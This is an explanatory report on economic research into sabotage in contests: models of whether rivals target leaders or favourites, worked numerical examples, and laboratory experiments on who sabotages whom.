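# Evidence on whether leading competitors attract more sabotage

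## What is being measured: sabotage, leaders and targets

In economics, "sabotage in contests" means harm that competitors do to one another in order to win. For example, a footballer might bring down an opponent who is about to score, or an office worker who wants a promotion might keep a useful document to himself. Economic models of sabotage date from the 1980s, and since the late 1990s researchers have compared them with behaviour in workplaces, sports leagues, laboratory experiments and online competitions. Much of this work bears on whether competitors direct their sabotage at whoever is ahead.

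Employers want to know whether leading competitors attract more sabotage because a firm loses most when colleagues spoil the work of its best employee. The question also matters to governments. States have attacked their rivals' weapons programmes, and several of these states, along with the companies based in them, now compete to build the most capable AI systems. Evidence about people competing for modest prizes is far easier to collect than evidence about states, but whether it applies to states depends first on what the studies measured.

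### Contests and their prizes

In a contest, rivals compete for a prize by spending resources they cannot recover. For example, a firm that finishes second in a patent race does not get its research budget back. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic research, lists sports, lobbying, legal disputes, patent races and war as contests.

Three employees who each earn 50,000 a year might compete for promotion to one manager's post that pays 70,000. The prize spread, meaning the difference between what the winner and a loser receive, is then 20,000. Each employee can put in more productive effort, the economists' term for resources spent on improving one's own performance. They can also commit sabotage, a deliberate and costly act that lowers a rival's chance of winning, such as failing to pass on a message from a rival's client. Chowdhury and Gürtler give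 a real case from Microsoft, which used to rank employees against each other. An engineer there reported that people would openly sabotage their colleagues' efforts, including by withholding information.

Chowdhury and Gürtler write the payoff that competitor i can expect as

π_i = w₂ + p_i(e, s) × Δw − c_i(e_i, s_i)

Here w₂ is what a loser receives, Δw is the prize spread, and p_i is competitor i's chance of winning, which depends on everyone's productive effort (e) and sabotage (s). The last term, c_i, is the cost to i of his own effort and sabotage. An act of sabotage is worthwhile when the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the prize spread, exceeds its cost. If withholding the message raises an employee's chance of promotion by five percentage points, it is worth 1,000 to him in the first year (5% of 20,000). He gains only if this outweighs the trouble of doing it, the risk of discovery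 and his bad conscience.

Sabotage has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. Chowdhury and Gürtler quote a dictionary definition that covers damage to equipment, weapons and buildings, whereas economists took their sense of the term from the workplace. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, concluded that smaller pay differences between colleagues reduce uncooperative behaviour where pay depends on comparison. He defined sabotage as any costly action by which one worker lowers another's output. The action need not be illegal. Amegashie (2013), in an earlier overview also called *Sabotage in Contests*, points out that negative election advertising is lawful. Smearing a rival, tripping a footballer and bombing a factory can therefore all count as sabotage, but a finding about one may not apply to the others.

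### Cheating, punishment and spite

Several kinds of misconduct look like sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish them by whom the act damages and what the person committing it hopes to gain. A saboteur damages a rival for a material benefit, a better chance of winning.

Cheats usually inflate their own performance. A cyclist who takes a banned drug goes faster, while his rivals ride as well as before. An illegal act that harms an opponent is both cheating and sabotage. For example, Chowdhury and Gürtler mention the claim that the boxer Sonny Liston had a banned substance on his gloves that irritated the eyes of Cassius Clay, later Muhammad Ali, during a heavyweight title fight.

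People punish others for breaking a norm or behaving unfairly, often with nothing to gain. Punishment is harder to distinguish from sabotage when powerful people set the norm. Burma's military rulers "punished" Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party received 59% of the vote in the 1990 election, with house arrest, which Chowdhury and Gürtler class as sabotage of a political rival. Spite is harm done for its own sake. In some experiments, people pay to destroy other participants' money and gain nothing except perhaps satisfaction.

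Anyone counting harmful acts cannot see the motives behind them. A defender who kicks a striker may want to prevent a goal or may be retaliating for an earlier kick. If the best players also provoke the most resentment, a count of kicks will overstate how much of the harm is strategic. Requiring sabotage to bring a material benefit is also a little strict. *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a study of judo by Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), cites an experiment in which participants sabotaged each other for status, with no money at stake, and still counts this as sabotage.

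### Attackers and targets

Every act of sabotage has an attacker and a target, and studies often conflate the question of who attacks with the question of whom they attack. Chowdhury and Gürtler separate the two questions by writing s_ij for the sabotage that competitor i directs against competitor j. Summing s_ij over every j gives the total sabotage that i commits, and summing over every i gives the total that j suffers.

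With only two competitors, the total sabotage one commits equals the total the other suffers. A finding that the leader suffers more attacks therefore means only that the laggard attacks more, since the laggard had no other target to choose.

With three competitors the sums come apart. Suppose that A is the strongest candidate for the promotion, and that over a year the three employees commit the following numbers of hostile acts (the figures are invented):

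| Attacker | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 4 | – | 0 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 0 | – | 3 |
| Total suffered | 7 | 5 | 1 | 13 |

A attacks most often and is also attacked most often. This cannot happen with only two competitors, because whichever attacks more is attacked less. The rows for B and C show rivals singling out the strongest competitor, since each could attack either A or someone weaker and chose A every time. Münster's (2006) *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* assumes at least three contestants throughout for this reason. In its model, everyone else does more damage to the stronger of two rivals than to the weaker, which requires at least a third contestant.

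Researchers can learn more from two-competitor contests by comparing many pairings. Balafoutas and colleagues recorded 1,422 judo fights and entered each fighter's ranking and the opponent's ranking separately in their statistical model, so they could test whether a fighter of a given strength commits more offences against a stronger opponent. This is more informative than finding only that the weaker fighter offends more often. It still doesn't show a choice of target, because a fighter has only one opponent in each fight. A strong opponent also attacks more, which creates more occasions for an illegal block. Weaker competitors may also foul more because they gain less from honest effort, largely regardless of who the rival is.

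### Favourites and leaders

"Ahead" is ambiguous too. The favourite is the stronger competitor before the contest begins, and the underdog is the weaker one. The leader is the competitor in front at a given moment during the contest, and the laggard is the one behind. For example, a world champion who concedes an early score is both a favourite and a laggard.

Researchers identify favourites from something they know in advance. Balafoutas and colleagues use world rankings. Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2004), in *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests*, created favourites in the laboratory by giving some participants a lower cost of effort than others. Leaders, by contrast, emerge only during the contest. Among three people of equal ability, one can lead after the first round, perhaps by luck.

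Whether rivals target the leader or the favourite affects what a finding implies. If they target the leader, a competitor can avoid sabotage by staying behind until late in the contest, and an organiser can protect the leader by keeping interim scores secret. Neither does much to protect a favourite whose reputation everyone knows. The favourite and the leader are often the same person, and a lead is evidence of ability, so rivals who knew nothing about one another at the start will read the first-round scores as a ranking of ability. To isolate the effect of the lead, a researcher needs competitors of equal ability or a measure of their ability from before the start.

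A study of contests with three or more competitors might find that underdogs do most of the attacking, that laggards do, that attackers target the favourite, or that they target the leader. None of these findings implies any of the others.

### What researchers can record

Most sabotage leaves no record, because people who spread a false rumour or delete a colleague's file know they are breaking rules and hide it. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011) write that reliable data on sabotage almost don't exist. Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field studies outside sport. The early exception they name is a survey of Australian employees, who helped each other less when their own pay depended on relative performance, though less help is only an indirect sign of sabotage. Researchers who want to know who harms whom therefore need settings where the harmful acts are visible, and they have mostly relied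 on laboratory choices, sporting offences and hostile ratings.

In laboratory experiments, participants can pay to damage a rival, and the experimenters record what they do. Harbring and colleagues put people in groups of three. Each participant first chose a low or a high level of sabotage against each of the other two, which made effort more expensive for those rivals, and then chose how much effort to spend. A random draw decided the winner, with each participant's chance equal to their share of the group's total effort (a lottery contest). The experimenters therefore observed every s_ij in the group, and they knew who the favourites were because they had assigned them. However, the stakes are small and the setting is artificial. Participants also respond to wording, as Harbring and Irlenbusch saw less sabotage when the instructions called it by that name.

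In sport, referees record offences as they happen. Studies of football count fouls, yellow cards and red cards, and sometimes the number of defenders in a team, although fielding defenders is legal. Balafoutas and colleagues count the shido, a penalty for a minor breach of judo's rules. They argue that it meets Lazear's definition of sabotage because the fighter typically gives something up to hinder the opponent's attack. Bending back an opponent's finger to break a grip fits that description well, but the penalty also covers an excessively defensive posture and stepping out of the contest area, which look more like self-protection. A count of penalties also omits whatever the referees missed, and it will be misleading if they judge strong and weak fighters differently.

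Some online contests let entrants rate each other's work, so an entrant can hurt a rival with a low score. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) analyses 38 million such ratings of more than 150,000 submissions to Threadless, an online community that runs design contests. Because a low score may be honest, the researchers compare the ratings a member gives while competing with those the same member gives in weeks without an entry. They treat the latter as sincere, since a member who isn't competing gains nothing by marking others down. Each rating has a known author and recipient, and each contest has many entrants, so they can identify attackers and targets separately.

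In all of these settings an experimenter, a referee or a website owner is watching. Being watched probably matters most when the target can find out who was responsible. In the experiment by Harbring and colleagues, sabotage fell when participants learned who had sabotaged them. If competitors fear retaliation from strong rivals more than from weak ones, data on open sabotage could understate how often strong rivals are sabotaged in secret.

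### The claim to test

Chowdhury and Gürtler conclude that "most sabotage activities are aimed at the ablest player". This is a claim about who gets targeted, and "ablest" refers to favourites, who may not be leading. The studies they cite give mixed support. In an experiment with groups of three, participants could choose which rival to sabotage, but they directed more sabotage at whoever was leading at the start of the final round. Other studies cover football matches, judo fights and two-person laboratory contests, where an attacker had only one opponent to harm. Chowdhury and Gürtler also describe models in which competitors do better to sabotage a weaker rival, so even in theory the claim holds only under certain conditions.

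## Why theory expects leaders to be attacked, and when it does not

In most promotion contests only one person gets the job, so an employee who wants it has to beat the strongest of the other candidates. Harming a weak candidate achieves little, because that candidate was unlikely to win anyway. The prediction that rivals sabotage whoever is ahead rests on this argument and on some assumptions about the contest that do not always hold.

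### Beating the best rival

Chowdhury and Gürtler put the argument formally. Competitor i wins if his performance, y_i, is higher than the best performance among his rivals. If he is sure that rival j will outperform the other rivals, his chance of winning is the probability that y_i exceeds y_j. Harming anyone else does not change that probability, so he should sabotage j or nobody.

Competitors are rarely that sure, so harming a weaker rival usually has some value. An example constructed for this report shows how much. A has 10 points, while B and C have 8 each. Each then adds either 0 or 3 points with equal chance. The highest total wins, and a random draw settles ties. A's 2-point lead could come from an earlier round or from a known advantage in ability, since the arithmetic is the same.

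B can win only if A adds nothing and B adds 3. Even then he has to share his luck with C, who may also add 3 and force a draw. B's chance is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Now let B take 2 points from one rival before the final scores come in:

| B takes 2 points from | A's chance of winning | B's chance | C's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| A | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
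| C | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

Attacking A raises B's chance of winning by 0.146, more than twice the 0.0625 that B gains by attacking C. Attacking C does more visible damage, since it reduces C's chance to zero, but two thirds of that lost chance goes to A, who was already the likely winner.

### From the three-way duel to the office

The idea that leaders attract attacks is older than the economics of sabotage. In 1954 the economist Martin Shubik analysed a "truel", a duel between three people, and found that the best shot is not necessarily the most likely to survive. Suppose, for example, that A never misses, B hits four times in five and C hits half the time, and that they fire in turn. If B shoots C, A kills B with the next shot, so B has to aim at A. A aims at B because he would rather face C's shot than B's. Nobody aims at C, whose best plan is to fire into the air until one of the others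 is dead. If chance decides whether A or B fires first, C survives 52% of the time, A 30% and B 18%.

A is dangerous in the truel because he is the best at harming others, whereas the candidate to beat for a promotion is the one who does the best work, and he may be a poor saboteur. The best target can therefore depend on whether a rival's strength lies in sabotage or in work.

Lazear's 1989 paper provided the basic model of sabotage between colleagues, but Münster points out that Lazear didn't consider workers who direct their sabotage at stronger rivals. Chen (2003) took up that question in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, using a model in which workers differ in both productive ability and skill at sabotage. He found that abler workers attract more attacks when only the winner gains, so the best candidate does not always have the best chance of promotion. The attacks a worker attracts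 depend on his productive ability relative to his skill at sabotage in Chen's model, but only on his productive ability in Münster's.

Münster also shows why the argument survives when nobody knows who will perform best. Let y_ij be the margin by which i expects to beat j, which is negative if he expects to lose. Luck then adds to or subtracts from everyone's output. For any given amount of luck ε on i's side, the gain to i from destroying one unit of j's output is proportional to

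f(y_ij + ε) × F(y_ik + ε)

F is the probability that i beats a given rival, and f is how fast that probability rises as the rival's output falls. The formula multiplies the two because beating j helps i only if he also beats k. Suppose i has a 30% chance of beating strong j and a 60% chance of beating weak k, so his chance of beating both is 18%. Ten more percentage points against j would raise it to 24%, but ten more against k would raise it to only 21%, so i gains more by improving the smaller of the two chances.

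This could fail if an attack moved the odds against k much more than the odds against j. Münster rules that out by assuming that luck follows a "log-concave" distribution, as the bell curve and most commonly used distributions do. From this he derives his result that stronger rivals, meaning those with higher expected output, suffer more.

Chowdhury and Gürtler include a model of attack campaigning in elections among those in which the ablest of three or more contestants is sabotaged most. A two-player model of football also predicts more sabotage against the stronger side, because the weaker side gains less from honest effort.

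### How far sabotage levels the field

If everyone attacks the strongest competitor, his advantage shrinks. In Münster's simplest case, each unit of sabotage destroys a unit of output and takes the same effort whichever rival it targets. If all competitors sabotage all their rivals, each has the same chance of winning, however much they differ in ability, because a saboteur would otherwise shift effort from less likely winners to more likely ones until all his rivals were equally likely to win.

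This can hide large differences in costs. With two strong competitors and one weak one, Münster calculates that the weak one can still win a third of the time when his costs, for both work and sabotage, are up to two and a half times as high as theirs. With one strong competitor and two weak ones, his formula gives a limit of 1.6 times. Beyond that limit, the two weak competitors attack only the strong one, who still wins more often than they do.

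If talent seems not to affect who gets promoted, the cause could be heavy sabotage of talented workers or a contest decided mostly by luck. Win rates alone are therefore weak evidence about sabotage.

The model predicts how much sabotage each competitor commits and suffers, but it is less informative about who attacks whom, because many arrangements produce the same totals. It is consistent with one rival doing most of the damage to the leader, and also with all rivals contributing equally.

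The strongest competitors may also choose not to enter. Able people who work harder and suffer more attacks can end up worse off than the less able, and Münster gives conditions under which only the least able want to enter. This makes the theory harder to test, because if the people who would have drawn the most sabotage stay out, a count of attacks among those who entered will understate how much sabotage the strongest attract.

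### The free-rider problem

In the points example, B's attack on A raises both B's and C's chances of winning from 0.1875 to 0.333, even though C does nothing. Konrad's study of lobbying, *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (2000), identified this as a general feature of sabotage. Harming one competitor helps all the others, whereas productive effort benefits only the person who makes it.

Suppose the prize spread is 20,000, as in the promotion example, and an attack costs 2,500 in trouble and risk. B's attack on A is worth 2,917 to him, so he would attack if he expected C to do nothing. If he expected C to attack A, he would do better to wait, because a second attack would raise his chance of winning only from 0.333 to 0.4375. That increase is worth 2,083, less than the attack costs. B and C both want A to be attacked, but each would prefer the other to do it.

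The problem gets worse as the field grows. If A faces nine rivals instead of two, each on 8 points, an attack that brings A down to their level raises each rival's chance from 0.055 to 0.1. This gain of 0.045 is less than a third of the gain with two rivals. At a cost of 2,500, nobody would now attack, although the nine together would gain about 8,000. Konrad therefore calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon, meaning that it occurs in contests with few competitors.

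Free-riding reduces the amount of sabotage more than it changes the choice of target. In the three-person example, B's attack on C also helps the bystander A, the person B most needs to beat. A leader in a crowded field may therefore suffer few attacks even though he remains the best target for anyone who does attack.

### Leaders beyond reach

If A has 14 points instead of 10, his lowest possible total is 14 and the highest that B or C can reach is 11, so he is certain to win. Even if B takes 2 points from him, A's lowest total is 12 and he still wins. The attack only leaves B worse off, so a sensible B gives up or tries to win something else.

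If B and C both attacked, they could bring A back to 10 points and restore their own chances to 0.1875 each, worth 3,750. At a cost of 2,500 each, this pays if both go ahead, but a rival who attacks alone wastes his money. Whether rivals can pull a leader back therefore depends on their combined strength and on whether they can trust each other to act.

*Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2010) models a contest with three players and two rounds. In the final round, the leader attracts more sabotage if his competitors can still catch him. If the players start level, none of them works or sabotages in the first round, because they foresee that a lead would only make them a target. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a later model by Gürtler and Münster in which being sabotaged also hurts psychologically, and players may help their rivals early on or even sabotage themselves to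 avoid getting ahead.

Both models make the theory harder to test. If competitors hide their strength until the end, few early leaders will appear in the data, and those who do may be unusual, for example because they are too far ahead to worry about sabotage.

Gürtler and Münster find that if the three players differ in ability from the start, first-round sabotage may concentrate on an underdog rather than a favourite. Chowdhury and Gürtler explain that players may want to eliminate a weak rival from the competition. An underdog is already close to being out of contention, so a modest attack may eliminate him, while the same attack on a favourite would only reduce his lead. Attacks on weak competitors early in a long contest therefore aren't evidence against the theory.

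### When a weaker rival is the better target

**Lottery contests.** Harbring and colleagues used a lottery contest, where nobody has to outperform the best rival, since even the person who spent least may win the draw. Sabotage raises the victim's cost of effort, in proportion to what it was before. From the equilibrium efforts that Harbring and colleagues derive, competitor i's chance of winning works out as

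p_i = 1 − 2K_i / (K₁ + K₂ + K₃)

where K_i is his cost per unit of effort after any sabotage. His expected gain, before paying for his own sabotage, is the prize spread times p_i squared. The formulas hold as long as nobody's cost is so high that he gives up.

The following figures are again the author's own arithmetic. Suppose the favourite's unit cost is 1 and each underdog's is 1.5. The favourite then wins half the time and each underdog a quarter. If an underdog raises the favourite's cost by half, all three costs are 1.5 and his chance of winning rises to 0.333. If he instead raises the other underdog's cost by half, from 1.5 to 2.25, his chance rises to 0.368. With a prize spread of 20,000, his expected gain is 2,222 if he attacks the favourite and 2,715 if he attacks the other underdog, so the weaker rival is the better target.

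This follows from the formula, in which a competitor's chance of winning depends on his own cost and the sum of all three costs. An attacker therefore benefits according to how much a rival's cost rises, regardless of which rival it is. Raising a cost of 1.5 by half adds 0.75 to the sum, while raising a cost of 1 by half adds 0.5. If sabotage instead added a flat 0.5 to the victim's cost, attacking either rival would leave the attacker with a 0.333 chance of winning. The preference for attacking the weaker rival therefore depends on the assumption that obstruction adds more to a slow worker's cost than to a quick worker's. That is plausible for a lost document that someone has to rewrite, but less so for a fee or a fixed delay.

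With the costs and prizes used in the experiment, the model predicts that everyone sabotages everyone as much as the rules allow, with no difference between favourites and underdogs. Harbring and colleagues still expected underdogs to sabotage favourites more than each other, because favourites would look like the more serious competitors. That expectation is reasonable but doesn't follow from their model.

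Many contests reward more than first place, and some mainly punish the last. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) analyses three competitors who receive a first, second or third prize. If the second and third prizes are equal, only winning matters, and competitors benefit from sabotaging the favourite. If the first and second prizes are equal, only avoiding last place matters, and competitors benefit from sabotaging the underdog. The second result requires an assumption about how luck is distributed, which the bell curve satisfies.

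The points example gives the same answer. With A on 10 and B and C on 8, B comes last with probability 0.4375. Taking 2 points from A lowers this to 0.333, and taking 2 from C lowers it to 0.25, so an employee in B's position who fears dismissal for ranking last should attack C. When both gaps between prizes matter, B should, with these numbers, attack A only if the gap between first and second prize is larger than the gap between second and third. The same employees may therefore choose different victims under a different pay scheme. Huang and colleagues suggest that organisers can use this to protect the strongest competitors by spreading the prizes.

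**Knockout competitions.** A semi-finalist may care who wins the other semi-final. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) models four players, ranked 1 to 4 by how much they value winning, which stands in for ability. In each match, the player who puts in more effort always wins. Before the semi-finals, any player can help the weaker player in the other match, which indirectly sabotages the stronger one. Players cannot sabotage their current opponent.

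If player 1 meets player 3 and player 2 meets player 4 in the semifinals, there is an equilibrium in which only player 1 intervenes. He helps player 4, whom he would rather face in the final than player 2. Suppose the players' valuations are 100 apart. Without help, player 4 would almost certainly lose to player 2. When player 1 spends 25 on helping, player 4 wins about 71% of the time, and player 1's expected payoff rises from 100 to about 146.

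Here the ablest player does all the sabotage and suffers none, whereas the usual picture is of underdogs pulling down a favourite. He still targets the strongest rival he can expect to face, player 2, as the basic argument predicts. Player 3 doesn't join in because he expects to lose to player 1 and so gains nothing from weakening a possible opponent in the final. The draw alone can determine whether any sabotage occurs, since nobody sabotages anyone if the two strongest players meet in one semi-final and the two weakest in the other.

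**Teams.** Chowdhury and Gürtler also describe a model by Gürtler (2008) of a contest between two teams, in which each side may do best to attack the other's weakest member. This happens when team members depend on each other's work and each member's extra effort yields less and less. For example, if a team's output is the product of its two members' contributions, 9 and 4, it produces 36. Taking 1 from the stronger member's contribution reduces output to 8 × 4 = 32, while taking 1 from the weaker member's reduces it to 9 × 3 = 27.

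**Easy victims.** Münster's main results assume that every rival is equally easy to harm. In a version of the model without this assumption, competitors who are easier to sabotage attract more of it and win less often. New employees, for example, are easy to sabotage because they depend on colleagues for information about the job. Münster notes that some studies of workplace bullying find victims who are unusually conscientious and ambitious, while others find victims who are unassertive and handle conflict badly. His model allows for both, since people may be sabotaged because they threaten their rivals' chances or because they are easy to harm.

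Strong competitors may also be riskier to attack if they are better able to retaliate. Münster leaves this out by assuming that all rivals are equally difficult and risky to harm.

### Conditions for the prediction

No single model contains all of these complications. Taken together, they suggest that most sabotage should fall on the leader or favourite when the following conditions hold:

- There are at least three competitors.
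- Most of the reward goes to first place, and coming last is not much worse than coming second.
- The best performance wins, apart from some luck. In a lottery contest, it matters how much an attack raises a rival's costs and not how strong that rival is.
- The leader is within reach of an attack by one rival, or by several who can rely on each other, and the attackers have a real chance of winning themselves.
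- Few enough rivals share the benefit that at least one of them finds the attack worth its cost.
- The leader is no harder to damage than the others and no more likely to retaliate.
- The attackers know who the strongest rival is. Münster expects this of colleagues who work closely together, and much less of people in separate offices.
- The contest is in its last round, and the competitors are individuals rather than teams.

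## Laboratory tournaments

Laboratory experimenters can create most of the conditions under which rivals should, in theory, attack whoever is ahead. They can set the number of competitors, the value of first place and who starts with an advantage, and they can make every rival equally easy to harm. Some economists have created favourites before play began, while others have let a leader emerge and then recorded whom the rest attacked.

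### Favourites created by the experimenter

The experiment that Harbring and colleagues circulated in 2004 and published in 2007 bears most directly on the choice of target. Its 180 students stayed in fixed groups of three for 30 rounds. To sabotage a rival, a player sent him a "B" instead of an "A", which cost the sender 5 Talers, the laboratory's currency. Everyone then saw all three players' resulting costs and chose an effort level from 0 to 300. The winner of a lottery received 1,500 Talers and the losers 500 each. At 1,200 Talers to the euro, the difference was worth about 83 cents a round. The instructions did not mention sabotage, contests or prizes.

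A draw of cards decided which players were favourites and which were underdogs. Underdogs paid 40% more than favourites for the same effort. One B raised a player's costs by 20% and two raised them by 40%, so a favourite with two Bs had the same costs as an underdog with none. Groups had three favourites, two favourites and an underdog, or one favourite and two underdogs. Half the participants could see who had sent each B, while the software hid the sender from the other half. There were ten groups for each combination of group type and sender visibility.

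The table gives the percentage of opportunities that attackers used against each kind of target.

| Group | Attacker and target | Saboteurs hidden | Saboteurs revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three favourites | Favourite against favourite | 48.0 | 54.4 |
| Two favourites, one underdog | Favourite against favourite | 61.2 | 41.8 |
| | Favourite against underdog | 54.5 | 36.3 |
| | Underdog against favourite | 49.5 | 43.2 |
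| One favourite, two underdogs | Underdog against favourite | 73.7 | 55.7 |
| | Underdog against underdog | 66.8 | 41.8 |
| | Favourite against underdog | 49.8 | 60.7 |

Participants sabotaged each other far less than the full sabotage the model predicts. When saboteurs were hidden, all three players sabotaged both of their rivals in at most 12% of contests in any type of group.

Two kinds of player could choose between a strong target and a weak one. An underdog in a group with one favourite could attack either the favourite or the other underdog, and Harbring and colleagues expected the underdogs to form an unspoken "alliance" against the favourite. A favourite in a group with two favourites could attack either the other favourite or the underdog, and they expected a "battle of the giants" between the favourites. The favourite drew more sabotage in all four comparisons, by between 5 and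 14 percentage points, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. The alliance result was significant only when participants could see who had sabotaged them. The battle of the giants result was significant only when they could not, and only at the 10% level. The tests were also one-tailed, meaning that they could detect only a difference in the expected direction, which makes significance easier to reach.

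The preference for attacking favourites went slightly against the players' financial interest. In this lottery contest, sabotage helps the attacker more when the rival's costs are already high. The published parameters imply that, if nobody else sabotaged, an underdog would gain about 21 Talers by attacking the favourite and 29 by attacking the other underdog, before paying the 5 Talers for sabotage. Participants seem to have targeted the person most likely to win, as they might in an ordinary promotion contest. The 8 Talers they gave up were worth less than a cent, so few of them can have noticed the difference.

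Harbring and colleagues also report that, when saboteurs were hidden, a lone favourite suffered 73.7% of the attacks his rivals could have made on him, against 58.3% for each underdog. This is their most statistically secure finding about who gets sabotaged, but it overstates how much people targeted the favourite. Underdogs attacked more than the favourite did, and both of the favourite's rivals were underdogs, while each underdog had only one underdog as a rival. Comparing only the underdogs' choices reduces the gap from 15 percentage points to 7.

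### The mix of favourites and underdogs

The other three hypotheses concern changes in the number of favourites. Harbring and colleagues expected underdogs to attack favourites less when there were more favourites, because underdogs would see little hope of winning ("resignation"). Underdogs used 73.7% of their chances to attack a lone favourite, but 49.5% of their chances to attack either of two favourites. The difference was smaller when saboteurs were revealed, at 55.7% and 43.2%. Resignation was the only one of the five hypotheses to hold in both settings.

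Financial incentives explain little of this drop, since by the same calculation an attack on a favourite was worth 21 Talers to an underdog when there was one favourite and 18 when there were two. Underdogs seem to have given up because of how they saw the contest, so a strong competitor may attract less sabotage from weaker rivals when another competitor is equally strong.

Under the "visibility" hypothesis, favourites should attack each other less when everyone is a favourite, since nobody stands out. This held when saboteurs were hidden. Favourites used 48.0% of their chances to attack each other in groups of three favourites, and 61.2% in groups of two favourites and an underdog. When participants could see who had attacked them, the order reversed, with 54.4% in the all-favourite groups and 41.8% in the mixed groups. Under the "superiority" hypothesis, favourites should attack an underdog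 less when there are more favourites. This held only when saboteurs were revealed. Favourites then used 36.3% of their chances to attack a lone underdog, and 60.7% of their chances to attack each of two underdogs.

Six of the ten tests therefore came out as expected, counting those that passed only at the 10% level. With ten groups of each kind, a few unusually hostile trios could move any of these percentages by several points. The two settings also provide a rough check on each other, and only one of the five hypotheses held in both.

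Favourites kept an advantage despite sabotage. When saboteurs were hidden, a lone favourite won 43.3% of contests and each underdog won 28.3%. The favourite did only a little worse than the model predicts if everyone suffers equal sabotage, which is 47.4% for the favourite and 26.3% for each underdog. Some of the shortfall must come from the underdogs' effort, which was far above the model's prediction.

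Another result suggests that sabotage may hurt a favourite more than the model predicts. In rounds where two favourites had each received one B and the underdog none, the underdog still had the highest costs but put in more effort than the favourites, though the difference was only weakly significant. Harbring and colleagues suggest that deliberate harm discourages people more than a handicap assigned at the start of the game. A few participants, however, responded to sabotage by both rivals by spending more on effort than the prize spread was worth.

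### Revealed saboteurs and retaliation

When participants could see who had sabotaged them, they retaliated. In all three kinds of group, players were more likely to sabotage a rival who had sabotaged them in the previous round than one who had not, although the difference was weak in groups of three favourites.

Total sabotage nevertheless fell from 55% of opportunities to 40% in groups with two favourites, and from 63% to 53% in groups with one. In groups of three favourites it rose from 48% to 54%, but Harbring and colleagues do not find that increase significant.

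Sabotage can fall even when victims retaliate, because victims who know the culprit do not have to guess whom to hit back. Many players who received one B from a hidden sender sabotaged both rivals. In groups with two favourites, favourites who had received one B sabotaged both rivals in the next round 46% of the time when the sender was hidden and 21% of the time when they knew the sender. Knowing the sender also made them more likely to sabotage just one rival (40% against 25%). In groups with two underdogs, underdogs sabotaged both rivals 58% of the time when they did not know the sender and 33% when they did. Guessing probably also spreads retaliation, since innocent players who are hit have a reason to strike back in the next round.

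Where two underdogs faced one favourite, exposure led them to cut their attacks on him by 18 points and their attacks on each other by 25, so it did not make them afraid of him in particular. The favourite suffered less sabotage than before, but a larger share of what the underdogs did. Perhaps two underdogs can keep a truce only if each can see whether the other has broken it.

### Leaders who emerge during play

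A leader, unlike a favourite, has to earn his position, and may hesitate to do so if it makes him a target. Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013) tested this in *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, using three-person contests that ran over more than one round. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that players with a lead going into the final round were sabotaged more than the others, and that the prospect of later sabotage reduced the incentive to work early. Both findings fit the two-round model that Gürtler and Münster published in 2010.

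Gürtler and colleagues also compared contests in which participants learned the interim results with contests in which they did not. Concealing the results raised productive effort. Their explanation is that rivals who cannot see the scores do not know whom to sabotage, so a participant can work hard in the first round without being sabotaged for it in the last.

Hidden scores could raise effort for other reasons, since a laggard who doesn't know he is behind has no reason to give up and a leader who doesn't know he is ahead has no reason to relax. Separating these explanations requires a contest where people see their rank but cannot sabotage. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) ran a similar experiment. As Chowdhury and Gürtler describe it, participants received a fixed wage regardless of performance. Some learned their rank, some did not, and a third group learned their rank and could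 also pay to damage others' performance. People who knew their rank performed significantly better than those who did not. Effort was significantly lower when people could also sabotage each other than when they only learned their rank, partly because they expected to be sabotaged.

Rank information therefore improved performance until participants could use it against each other. This supports the explanation Gürtler and colleagues give for their own result, though their contests had a prize and the fixed-wage experiment did not. The results Chowdhury and Gürtler report for the fixed-wage experiment cover how hard people worked and not which ranks were sabotaged. The experiment shows that people will pay to sabotage others for rank alone, but leaves open whether they prefer to target the leader.

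### Marking down a rival's work

*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007), a working paper whose final version appeared in 2010, let participants understate each other's work, which is closer to how colleagues usually harm each other than pressing a button to raise someone's costs. In sessions of eight, 160 students spent half an hour completing form letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. Each participant then counted the envelopes in each of the other seven boxes and graded the quality of one envelope from each box on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter did the same. Finally, a US Postal Service letter carrier with no stake in the outcome counted and graded everything. Participants who reported a lower count or grade than the letter carrier had, in effect, committed sabotage.

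Participants earned a dollar for each envelope, adjusted for quality. In the plain version, only the experimenter's assessment counted. One tournament added a $25 bonus for the person with the highest adjusted output. In another, pay and the bonus depended on the average of all eight assessments, so participants could lower a rival's chances by marking him down. Carpenter and colleagues also ran a version that counted the other participants' marks but had no bonus. It gave the same results as the plain version, and they combined the two.

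| Average per person | Envelopes produced | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by the other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| $25 bonus, rivals' marks ignored | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| $25 bonus, rivals' marks count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

Without a bonus, participants assessed each other slightly generously. When their assessments could affect who won a bonus, they marked the average rival down by about two envelopes. They assessed each rival separately, so they could choose whom to hurt.

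When their marks counted, participants systematically undercounted envelopes only for rivals who had produced more than they had. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that a rival who was four envelopes ahead would get credit for being three ahead. Quality grades left more room for dishonesty, and participants marked down a wider range of rivals. The estimates imply that they marked an equally productive rival down by about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a more productive rival down further. Only rivals who were about six or more envelopes behind received a fair or generous grade.

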